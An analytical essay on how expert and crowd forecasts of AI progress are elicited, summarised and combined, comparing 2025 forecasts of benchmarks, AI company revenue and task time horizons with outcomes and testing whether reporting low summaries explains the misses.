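*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date was 2050, assuming that this happens before 2100.

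Suppose someone gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Her unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Her unconditional median date is after 2050, when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%.

Her unconditional median depends on how she spreads the other 40% between 2050 and 2100. If she spreads it evenly, each year adds 0.8 percentage points, and her total reaches 50% after another 12.5 years. If she puts half of it in the 2050s, her total reaches 50% after five years. The table assumes an even spread and keeps the conditional median at 2050.

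| Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050 | Unconditional median |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2050 |
| 90% | 45% | about 2056 |
| 80% | 40% | about 2062 |
| 60% | 30% | about 2083 |
| Below 50% | Below 25% | After 2100, or never |

The panel's median probability of AGI by 2050 need not also be 40%, because the expert with the median probability may not be the expert with the median date. Here are two three-person panels, each with a median probability of 80% and a median date of 2050. The last column assumes that someone with a conditional median of 2035 puts 70% of her conditional probability before 2050, and that someone with a conditional median of 2080 puts 20% there.

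| Panel | Chance before 2100 | Median date if it happens | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 2035 | 67% |
| | 80% | 2080 | 16% |
| | 30% | 2050 | 15% |
| Second | 95% | 2050 | 48% |
| | 80% | 2035 | 56% |
| | 30% | 2080 | 6% |

The median probability of AGI by 2050 is 16% in the first panel and 48% in the second, but multiplying the medians of the experts' separate estimates gives 40% for both. To find a panel's real median, the institute has to multiply each expert's own numbers before taking the median, or ask the experts for the probability directly.

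### Combining the answers

Even with perfect questions, an analyst who asks several experts has to combine their answers. Suppose three experts have lognormal beliefs about the years until some event, all with σ = 1, and their medians are 10, 30 and 200 years. The analyst could take the median or mean of the three answers, or build a *pooled distribution* by averaging the three experts' probabilities at each date.

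| Method | Years until 20% likely | Until 50% likely | Until 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the answers | 13 | 30 | 70 |
| Mean of the years | 34 | 80 | 186 |
| Pooled distribution | 9 | 35 | 173 |

The mean of the years depends heavily on the expert who said 200. In the 2023 survey, the mean time until all tasks are 50% likely to be automated was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. For all occupations, the mean was about 784,000 years and the median was 70. A few respondents produced these high means by typing enormous numbers, perhaps to say "never".

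Pooling limits the influence of experts with distant forecasts, because no expert can give a date a probability below 0%. It also treats disagreement between experts as uncertainty. The pooled distribution above is wider than any single expert's because it covers both the expert who expects the event in 10 years and the one who expects it in 200. The median is just the middle expert's forecast, however far away those two forecasts are.

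The survey's earlier analysts pooled by averaging probabilities. Adamczewski compares their results with his own, which take the median and also combine tasks with occupations:

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
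| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His figure for occupations is 2110, slightly earlier than the 2116 Sarma and colleagues give. The 50% date in the last row is later in large part because the row includes occupations. Its 20% and 80% dates are close together partly because the row uses the median. In every case Adamczewski plotted, the median gave later dates than the average at low probabilities and earlier dates at high ones, making the forecast more confident overall.

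He doesn't claim that the median is better, and rates his confidence in that choice as "very low". But the median is convenient because he gets the same result whether he takes the median of the probabilities at each date or of the dates at each probability. These two methods correspond to the two forms of the survey question. With means, their results can differ by centuries.

Another method averages the logarithms of the odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p). If two experts say 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5%, while this method gives about 3.2%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, but the log-odds result falls to 1.0%. This sensitivity to very small probabilities is useful if the experts mean them, but can distort the result if they don't. Adamczewski could not apply the method directly because many of the fitted curves have values indistinguishable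 from 0% or 100%, and one such value determines the whole result.

To combine the two forms of the question, the analysts also have to fit a curve to each respondent's three answers. They usually use the gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable parameters and so cannot always pass through all three points. They chose the curve with the smallest squared error in the probabilities. Squared error penalizes a miss of five percentage points equally at 50% and at 99%, although the change in the odds is far larger at 99%. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski prefers the logarithmic penalty, which avoids such extremes. The choice of curve made little difference to the combined results, but the fitted curves badly misrepresented some individuals' answers.

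No method of combining answers works well when opinion is split into two camps. One cluster of respondents put the chance that all occupations would be automated by 2080 or 2100 near 0%, and another put it near 100%, so an average of about 50% would describe almost nobody's view. Adamczewski is much more confident about his other recommendation, to show the spread. In his combined figures, a quarter of experts gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance and a quarter gave it more than 60%.

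### Low, high, best guess, confidence

Some methods try to prevent these problems when the expert answers, instead of repairing them afterwards. The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is one of them. Experts first answer alone, then see and discuss one another's answers, and then answer again in private before an analyst combines the results. For each quantity, they answer four questions in a fixed order:

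1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the truth is between your low and high values?

The order is meant to stop the best guess from acting as an anchor. An engineer who starts with "16 weeks" may set her limits only a little above and below 16. If she first considers what would make the repair very short or very long, she has more of the range in mind when she chooses a best guess. The last question lets her choose an interval that means something to her and then say how sure she is of it. Many people find this easier than giving an interval for a set confidence level, such as 80%, and intervals given for a set level are usually too narrow.

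Because each expert chooses her own level of confidence, the analyst has to rescale the intervals before comparing them. Suppose the engineer gives a low of 12 weeks, a high of 24, a best estimate of 16 and a confidence of 60%. Her confidence matches her belief, since three of her five durations are between 12 and 24 weeks. To get an 80% interval, the analyst stretches both sides by 80/60, which gives about 10.7 to 26.7 weeks. But the wider interval contains the same three durations, so she would still give it only a 60% probability. Stretching the interval adds no information about long durations she didn't mention, so a client who cares about the 58-week case would do better to ask her about it.

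*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the protocol to estimate the risks of AI, mainly in cyberattacks. It divides a risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. Experts give a most likely value and a confidence interval for each part. The researchers then fit a distribution to each answer and sample from these distributions many times to get a distribution for the total damage.

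Multiplying the experts' best guesses would be simpler, but the result could be far too low. With lognormal beliefs and σ = 0.8, the most likely value is 38% of the mean. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success are independent and all have that σ, the product of their most likely values is about 6% of the mean of the product. Using the whole distributions avoids this, as long as the experts' best guesses are their most likely values. If an expert gives her median instead, treating it as the mode shifts the fitted distribution upwards.

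Murray and colleagues note that other fields, including environmental risk assessment and political science, already use the protocol. This shows that it is practical but not that it is accurate. The natural test of accuracy is to count how often the truth falls inside intervals that experts claim to be 80% sure of, and to compare the four questions with simpler ones on the same quantities. This test is hard to run for AI risk at present because, as Murray and colleagues say, there is hardly any data on harm that can be traced directly to AI systems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) still lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the obstacles to one of the main modelling approaches.

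## How much of the error in AI forecasts these effects explain

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, and the AI Futures Project ran a survey from November 2024 to January 2025 in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) lists the questions. Five were about *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks for testing AI systems, and the rest were about revenue, public concern and risk. The answers were public a year later, so the survey is a good place to check whether errors came from mistaken beliefs or from people with sound beliefs reporting numbers that were too low.

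### Forecast and outcome in 2025

Epoch AI compared the forecasts with the outcomes. The last column of the table covers respondents who also gave an 80% interval.

| Question | Figure at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
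| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7B | $16B | $30.4B | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the share of intervals in that row may refer to the older figure.)

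The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was too low on OSWorld, Cybench and revenue, and too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern. Actual revenue was nearly twice its forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its forecast.

The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast made before the announcement was below 24%, so o3 had beaten it a year early. The median forecast made afterwards was somewhat too high. These errors offset each other, and the combined median was within a percentage point of the outcome.

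The organisers told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for another OpenAI model. The median forecast was 27 points above the stated figure. Adding the same gain to 45% would have given 72% and halved the error. After reading the respondents' reasons, Epoch AI suggests that some also erred because they did not extrapolate the trend, and others because they expected companies to withhold high scores on a hacking test.

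These respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Most came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

### Older and newer forecasts

In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters give full probability distributions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each one, he found the percentile of the crowd's distribution at which the outcome fell. If the distributions are well calibrated, outcomes should be spread evenly over the percentiles, and for all the questions together they were. But progress on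 benchmarks was faster than the crowd expected, and growth in computing power and in the number of research papers was slower.

The forecasters didn't have to choose a summary, so choosing a low one cannot have caused these errors. The tournament also offered prize money, and Prieto judged the forecasts by the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule.

He is cautious about what the errors mean for AI, because some questions concerned supercomputers that hardly anyone uses to train AI, and most were due to resolve before or soon after the release of ChatGPT. The errors were also large. When the crowd was too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th.

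The statistician Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting project, which ran from 2021 to 2023, had a similar result for benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues report that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and that the actual results fell far into the upper tail of the forecasters' distributions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament has now provided a third test. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four outcomes that occurred:

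| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These are probabilities, so again the choice of summary can't explain the errors. The four surprises were all in the same direction, but they are not independent evidence, because language models improved faster than people expected and this pushed up all four results.

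The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology, and those forecasts help test the idea that people just report low numbers. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 0.01 million. Optimism about the technology explains both errors. A habit of reporting low numbers could explain the hydrogen forecast, but it would make the carbon forecast harder to explain, because that number was already 32 times too high.

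People who expect very fast AI progress have sometimes overestimated it. In discussing the AI Futures Project's review of its *AI 2027* predictions, readers remarked on how badly the prediction about *coding uplift*, the speed-up that programmers get from AI, had scored. One reader attributed this partly to an initial overestimate and partly to poor data. Some of the group's staff also took part in the AI Digest survey. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen had their worst results on RE-Bench, and Jonas Vollmer had his worst on SWE-bench Verified, in each case because they predicted too much progress. They still ranked 41st, 16th and 10th respectively out of 413.

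The direction changed again within months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that AI agents had improved at coding faster over the previous three to five months than the group had expected.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, had a similar experience. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in 2025 and badly underestimated revenue. She forecast a *time horizon* of 24 hours for the end of 2026. This measure, from the AI testing organisation METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The longest time horizon when she made the forecast was just under five hours. In her post *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that by early March the forecast already seemed clearly too conservative.

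Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress, and sometimes the same person has done both. A single reporting habit could cause both errors only if it pushed different kinds of answers in different directions.

### Was $16 billion a low summary?

An effect of the choice of summary is most likely to show up in the revenue forecast, because revenue has no upper limit and the forecast was far too low. The question asked for the three companies' combined annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. It did not specify which summary of their beliefs respondents should give or how errors would be penalized. The AI Futures Project treats each answer as the respondent's median and takes the median of those, but a respondent who gave the most likely figure would also have answered the question.

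Suppose that a typical forecaster had a lognormal belief. These are three ways in which she could have said $16 billion:

| Reading of her answer | σ | 80% range of her belief |
|---|---|---|
| It minimised her expected proportional error, and her median was $30.4B | 0.80 | $11B to $85B |
| It was her median, and her mean was $30.4B | 1.13 | $3.7B to $68B |
| It was her median, and she was moderately unsure | 0.8 (assumed) | $5.7B to $45B |

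The first row uses the result that, when the penalty is proportional error, the best report is exp(−σ²) times the median. Since 30.4/16 = 1.9, σ² must equal ln 1.9, or 0.64. The most likely value of a lognormal belief is also exp(−σ²) times the median, so the forecaster could have given the same report by stating the most likely value, without considering penalties.

A σ of 0.80 is not absurd for the revenue of such young companies, but this reading also requires her to have expected revenue to reach about 6.5 times the organisers' starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI read respondents' reasons and found that many of those who extrapolated assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, which does not fit the belief in the first row.

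The second row is even less plausible. It implies a 14% chance that the companies' revenue would fall below its starting figure, although the question quoted OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion for 2025. With a σ of 1.13, revenue also has only a 29% chance of reaching the mean.

On the third reading, the forecaster had the right kind of belief, reported its median and was unlucky. The outcome falls near the 79th percentile of her distribution, so she should have expected an outcome at least this high about one time in five.

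### How unsure the forecasters were

All three readings depend on σ, and other forecasts of the same quantity give some idea of its size. On Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2024), seven forecasters had a combined median of $15.7 billion, with quartiles of $8.7 billion and $29.8 billion. The outcome was just above the upper quartile. Nine people from a Harvard student group answered a second Metaculus question with the same wording (2025), and their median was $18.2 billion, with quartiles of $13.8 billion and $26.2 billion.

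For a lognormal distribution, σ is ln(Q3/Q1)/1.35, where Q1 and Q3 are the lower and upper quartiles. This gives 0.91 for the first group and 0.48 for the second. Both figures include disagreement between people as well as each person's own uncertainty. If disagreement accounted for half the variance in the first group, a typical member would have had a σ of about 0.64. There were so few forecasters that one more participant could easily have changed either figure.

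The intervals in the AI Digest survey are more informative, since they come from individuals and 111 valid ones were given for revenue. Of these, 57.7% contained the outcome, $30.4 billion, so more than half had an upper end at or above that figure. The typical upper end was probably not much higher. The 57.7% doesn't measure calibration, because all the intervals were for the same outcome.

This limits how much a low summary can explain. Suppose that the typical forecaster's upper end, her 90th percentile, was $30.4 billion, and that she reported $16 billion because it minimised her expected proportional error. The 90th percentile is exp(1.28σ) times her median, and her report is exp(−σ²) times her median, so

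σ² + 1.28σ = ln(30.4/16) = 0.64.

Solving gives σ = 0.39 and a median of about $18.6 billion. Her choice of summary would then account for $2.6 billion of the $14.4 billion shortfall, or less than a fifth. If her upper end was $35 billion, her median was about $19.6 billion and the share rises to a quarter.

The calculation has weak points. Giving an interval was optional, so the people who did may differ from the rest. The calculation also combines the median answer of one group with the typical upper end of another group's intervals, and possibly no respondent held both views. A median of $16 billion could come from 300 people who all believed roughly that, or from some who believed about $10 billion and others who believed about $25 billion. If the respondents were less sure than their intervals suggest, as people often are, the choice of summary could explain more of the error.

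### A starting figure that was four months old

The $4.7 billion starting figure is a better explanation. It was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion, 36% more. If a forecaster multiplied the figure she was given by the growth she expected, the low starting figure lowered her answer by the same proportion.

The median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the starting figure. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, which removes $5.8 billion, or 40%, of the shortfall without changing the expected growth. The rest of the shortfall arises because forecasters expected revenue to multiply by 3.4, and it multiplied by almost 4.8. For a forecaster with a median of $21.8 billion and a σ of 0.5, the outcome would be at about the 75th percentile.

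Cotra's account of her own miss supports this. She had predicted $17 billion, and at first thought she had misread the question as asking for total revenue during 2025, which came very close to her number. She then realised that she must have multiplied the starting figure by a growth factor, in which case the misreading made no difference. Her prediction was about 3.8 times the roughly $4.5 billion she remembers as the starting figure. Applied to $6.4 billion, the same factor would have given about $24 billion.

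Respondents could have corrected part of the error using the figures in the question. Binksmith and colleagues told them that OpenAI's annual revenue was $1.6 billion in December 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024, a factor of 2.25 in eight months. The same growth rate over the sixteen months from August 2024 to December 2025 would have produced $18.2 billion for OpenAI alone. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures in the same way adds roughly $6 billion. The total of about $25 billion is still too low, but much closer to the actual figure than $16 billion. A forecaster who treated the August figure as the value for December 2024 allowed for only twelve months of growth.

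OpenAI's revenue had risen by only $0.2 billion between June and August 2024, and a forecaster who noticed that might reasonably have expected slower growth. Many of these forecasters knew that revenue was multiplying but chose too small a multiple, as Wagenaar and Sagaria's subjects did.

For the end of 2026, Cotra forecast revenue of $110 billion, which she specified was her median, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. If her belief is roughly lognormal, its σ is about 0.96, and other summaries of it would be very different. The report with the lowest expected proportional error would be about $44 billion, and the mean would be about $174 billion.

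It may still prove too low. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that the whole generative AI industry had annualized revenue of about $175 billion in June 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic seem to make up most of the market for frontier AI. However, their reported revenues are not quite comparable enough to add together, because when customers buy through a cloud company, OpenAI counts only its own share of the payment while Anthropic counts the full amount. Anyone forecasting such a sum needs to know how the companies count revenue as well as which summary to report.

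### Levels and dates

A forecaster who reports a low number appears to expect slow progress if the question is how capable AI will be in two years, but fast progress if the question is how many years remain until some milestone.

Suppose a forecaster has a lognormal belief about the years until a milestone, with a median of 8 and a σ of 0.8. If she is scored on proportional error, her best report is about 4.2 years, roughly half her median, even though her belief hasn't changed.

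The two effects can occur together in one person. Imagine that AI systems can now do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles at a steady rate. The forecaster thinks that the doubling time is 4, 6, 8, 12 or 24 months, each with probability 1/5. In two years, the length will then be 64, 16, 8, 4 or 2 hours, and it will reach 8 hours after 12, 18, 24, 36 or 72 months. Depending on the summary, she will answer two questions as follows:

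| Summary she reports | Length of task in two years | Time until 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 8 hours | 24 months |
| Lowest expected proportional error | 2 hours | 18 months |
| Mean | 18.8 hours | 32.4 months |

Her medians are consistent, since both imply a doubling every 8 months. The answers in the second row are inconsistent, because a length of 2 hours in two years implies one doubling in 24 months, while 8-hour tasks in 18 months require a doubling every 6 months. She would seem like a sceptic from the first answer alone and an enthusiast from the second. Her means are inconsistent in the opposite direction, since the mean length is high but the mean date is late.

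Scoring by proportional error favors earlier dates only if the forecaster answers in years from now. If she gave a calendar year, such as 2034, and the scoring rule divided her error by the actual year, the divisor would be about 2,000 whatever the outcome. The penalty would then be almost proportional to absolute error, and her best answer would be the median.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel answered both kinds of question about the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time on METR's benchmark. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the starting value as 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026. The third and fifth columns below convert each median answer into the doubling time it implies.

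| Group | Longest task by end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Year of 8-hour tasks | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 18 to 23 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 8 to 13 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | over 4 years |

In every group, the date forecast implies slower progress than the level forecast. Reporting low numbers would produce the reverse, so it does not explain this pattern. Reporting means would produce a gap in this direction, but the date question asked for a median, the year by which the event was 50% likely. A simpler explanation is that people expected progress to slow after 2026. They may also have answered each question intuitively, without checking that their answers were consistent. METR also added a stronger model, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, to its results on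 May 8, so panelists who answered before that date had different evidence from those who answered after it.

Some forecasters derive the date from the level, so the two must agree. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes how the AI Futures Project does this with coding uplift. The project subtracts 1 from the uplift so that no speed-up counts as zero, estimates how fast the result is doubling, and extrapolates until the uplift reaches the level expected of an AI that could automate coding.

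With this method, a low estimate of the future growth rate moves the forecast date later, but a low estimate of the level that automation requires moves it earlier. Kokotajlo, for example, lowered his median for the required time horizon from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. Reaching one year instead of three takes 1.6 fewer doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the change moves his date about six months earlier, even if he thinks progress is no faster than before.

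### Near a benchmark's ceiling

Revenue and years remaining have a lower limit of zero and no upper limit. A benchmark score also has a maximum, and as scores approach it, the long tail of the distribution can shift from high values to low ones. If a forecaster expects a score near 90%, the actual score can be only about 10 points higher but much further below.

A forecaster might think that the best score on SWE-bench Verified will be 70%, 82%, 88%, 90% or 92%, with equal probability. Her median is 88%, the same as the survey's, and her mean is 84.4%. If her belief is right and she reports the median, she will overestimate the score by 3.6 points on average. A statistician who expected a mean would call her too optimistic about AI. If she were scored on proportional error instead, her best report would still be 88%, because the possible scores are all of similar size.

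Left skew of this kind could account for some of the survey's 7-point overestimate, but respondents' reasons suggest that it also reflects their beliefs about the benchmark's ceiling. Some argued that scores would climb quickly to around 90%, where the benchmark would stop distinguishing good systems. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, citing estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems contain errors. Those estimates now look too low. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500, had tests that reject correct solutions. A system that failed those 82 and solved the rest would score about 84%, so respondents who forecast scores near 90% may have overestimated the ceiling.

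A benchmark's maximum score can also be hard to identify. RE-Bench scores can exceed 1 because a system can beat the human solution that defines that value. Epoch AI averaged the estimated maximum scores for the seven tasks and got 1.82, but some respondents predicted higher scores, apparently without considering any limit.

Another difficulty is that a score can be converted into a failure rate, which reverses the direction of the error. The survey's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was that AI would fail on 12% of the problems, and it failed on 19.1%. The overestimate of AI's score is therefore an underestimate of its failure rate, which a low summary can produce. A forecaster whose median failure rate was 19.1% would minimise her expected proportional error by reporting 12% if her σ was about 0.68. If analysts can choose the scale after seeing the result, they can attribute almost any miss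 to a low summary, and the explanation is no longer testable. They have to use the scale on which people answered, which here was the score.

On that scale, the explanation fails for Cybench. Under proportional error, 62% would be the best report for a lognormal belief with a median of 82% and a σ of 0.53. But that belief gives a 35% chance to scores above 100%, which are impossible. If the forecaster moves that probability to scores below 100%, her belief becomes narrower and proportional error lowers her answer by less. The old starting figure, by contrast, could account for about half of that miss.

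In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the panel's median forecasts were low for the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contests, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of them by 2030. The long tail of possible scores lies above the forecast for those who expect low scores and below it for those who expect scores near the maximum. Asking both groups for a "best guess" could therefore pull the first group's answers down and push the second group's up, making the groups look further apart than their average expectations are.
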